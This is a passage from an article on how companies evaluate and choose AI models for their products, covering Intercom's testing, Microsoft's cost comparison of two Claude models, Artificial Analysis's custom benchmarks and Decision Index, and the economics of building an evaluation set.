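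According to OpenAI, Intercom tests each new OpenAI model on transcripts of real support conversations before trying it on live traffic. It checks whether the model follows multi-step instructions, such as those for refunds, and calls tools correctly. Models that do well then go into A/B tests that compare resolution rates and customer satisfaction. OpenAI's account promotes its own models, and Intercom's announcement of the switch praised Claude, but the two descriptions of the method agree.

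The choice of model also mattered less than the rest of the system for Fin, Intercom's support agent. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that Fin's resolution rate had risen from 30% to nearly 70%, and that most of the gain came from components around the main model, such as those that find and rank relevant documents. Cherny expects better models to replace such components. Both may be right about their own products, because a coding agent can search the files it is working with, while a support agent depends on what each business has written down and where.

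### A cheaper model that cost more

Microsoft (2026) used its own software tasks to compare Claude Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was 33% cheaper per token but often used many more tokens.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, per run | Sonnet 5, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading code | $0.55 | $2.01 |
| Software architecture | $0.54 | $0.47 |

On architecture tasks, the two models had the same completion rate and Microsoft found no improvement in quality. The code-upgrade figures come from 15 runs per model across three scenarios. With so few runs, one unusually large run can shift the average considerably, and in one scenario a single run used 47 times the usual number of tokens. The exact ratio between the models is therefore uncertain, but a team that had switched because of the list prices would have paid more than it expected. Microsoft sells access to models from several companies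 and publishes advice for developers on its platform, so it has some interest in encouraging them to measure.

### Custom benchmarks as a service

Services such as Arena's paid evaluations and Artificial Analysis's Optima, a tool for building custom benchmarks, fall between a public leaderboard and a private evaluation set. On its Optima page, Artificial Analysis concedes that a team can't tell from standardised benchmarks which model is right for its specific use.

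With Artificial Analysis' Optima, a team can upload existing examples, import its agent's traces, or describe the work and let an AI agent draft the tasks and marking criteria (*Announcing Optima*). Optima then runs the tasks on the chosen models and reports the score, cost and time for each. Either an LLM judge marks the answers against the criteria, or the team picks its preferred answers from a sample and Optima uses those preferences to rank the models on all the tasks.

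Marking is cheap. Standard judges cost $0.002 per criterion for each model, so marking 100 cases with four criteria each on four models would cost $3.20, plus the models' tokens. Premium judges on agent tasks cost $0.10 per criterion, or $160 in total. The shop could also connect its own agent to test its real harness alongside the bare models.

These tools spare a small team much of the engineering work, but not the expert's work. If the shop only describes its agent, the drafted tasks will probably miss the failures that nobody predicted. Imported traces are better, but the expert still has to read them. Artificial Analysis describes its criteria-based marking as deterministic, but a model does the marking, so the shop would have to check it against the expert's labels, as with any other LLM judge.

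The sample results on the same page show how hard it is to rank models with a small evaluation set. On 24 contract-review tasks, Claude Fable 5 scores 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Kimi K3 57. If these were simple pass rates, each would have a standard error of about 10 points. The costs per task differ much more clearly, at $0.18, $0.11 and $0.04 respectively, so it would be sensible to investigate Kimi K3 first.

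Artificial Analysis also has a Model Recommender, which suggests models according to how much a user cares about intelligence, speed and cost. It can save a team from reading several tables, but it doesn't take the user's application into account.

### Rankings for one kind of work

Rankings restricted to one kind of task are closer to an application than general rankings are. Arena's ranking for legal prompts, for example, can shorten a law firm's list of candidate models. But such rankings don't cover questions that depend on the user's own documents and present system. Early users of Optima built benchmarks for questions of this kind. One tested which model best matched lawyers' writing style, and another was meant to find a model that would cut the cost of a finance and accounting agent tenfold without a meaningful loss of quality.

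Artificial Analysis's Decision Index v2.1 covers a kind of work that the shop does need. It tests "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. The shop could use one to decide whether a message asks for a cancellation, an exchange or information. On most of the index, a question earns

score = 50 × (1 + c - (p - c)²)

where p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is 90% sure earns 99.5 points when it is right and 9.5 when it is wrong. At 50%, it earns 87.5 or 37.5. The formula therefore punishes confident mistakes, which ordinary accuracy ignores.

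Artificial Analysis explains the score as the average payoff, across all possible confidence levels, from answering questions above a given level and passing the rest on. The shop needs only one level. A handover to staff costs it $4 and a wrong cancellation costs $60, so the agent should act alone only when its confidence is above 93% (1 - 4/60 = 0.933). Two models with equal scores on the index could behave very differently above that level. The index also gives 30% of its weight to documents such as CVs, receipts and research papers, and only 10% to tool calling. It would help the shop find candidates for sorting messages, but the shop would then have to measure how often each candidate is wrong when it reports 93% confidence.

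### Choosing again every few months

An evaluation set is easier to justify when a team chooses models repeatedly, as teams do in practice. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a software team's log of its preferred models, has entries for 13 February, 23 February and 12 March. In the last one, the team switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for planning but kept an older model for writing code.

Suppose the shop spends 60 hours building its set, and the set cuts the work of comparing new models from 20 hours to four. The shop recovers those 60 hours by the fourth comparison. Larger companies can automate more of the work. Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026) describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, replays tasks from real users' projects and gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change. But such a set has to predict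 what users will experience, and Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which introduces a talk by the coding company Replit, says most teams can't build one that does.

As model prices fall, delaying a switch to a cheaper model costs more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarisation task with a GPT model, according to Chain of Thought, and saved nearly all of it by training a small open model for the job. Each week of delay in making that switch would have cost Intercom more than $50,000.

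The shop can't count on the rate Epoch estimates. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, and some of the fall may come from developers preparing their models for those benchmarks, so a cheap model that matches last year's score may still be worse at cancellations. The shop's model bill may also be too small for the savings to matter. If it pays $300 a month, even a free model would take ten months to recover the $3,000 spent on the evaluation set. But if the shop handles 10,000 cancellations a month and the set helps it reduce errors from 1% to 0.5%, it avoids 50 mistakes that cost $60 each and recovers the $3,000 in the first month.
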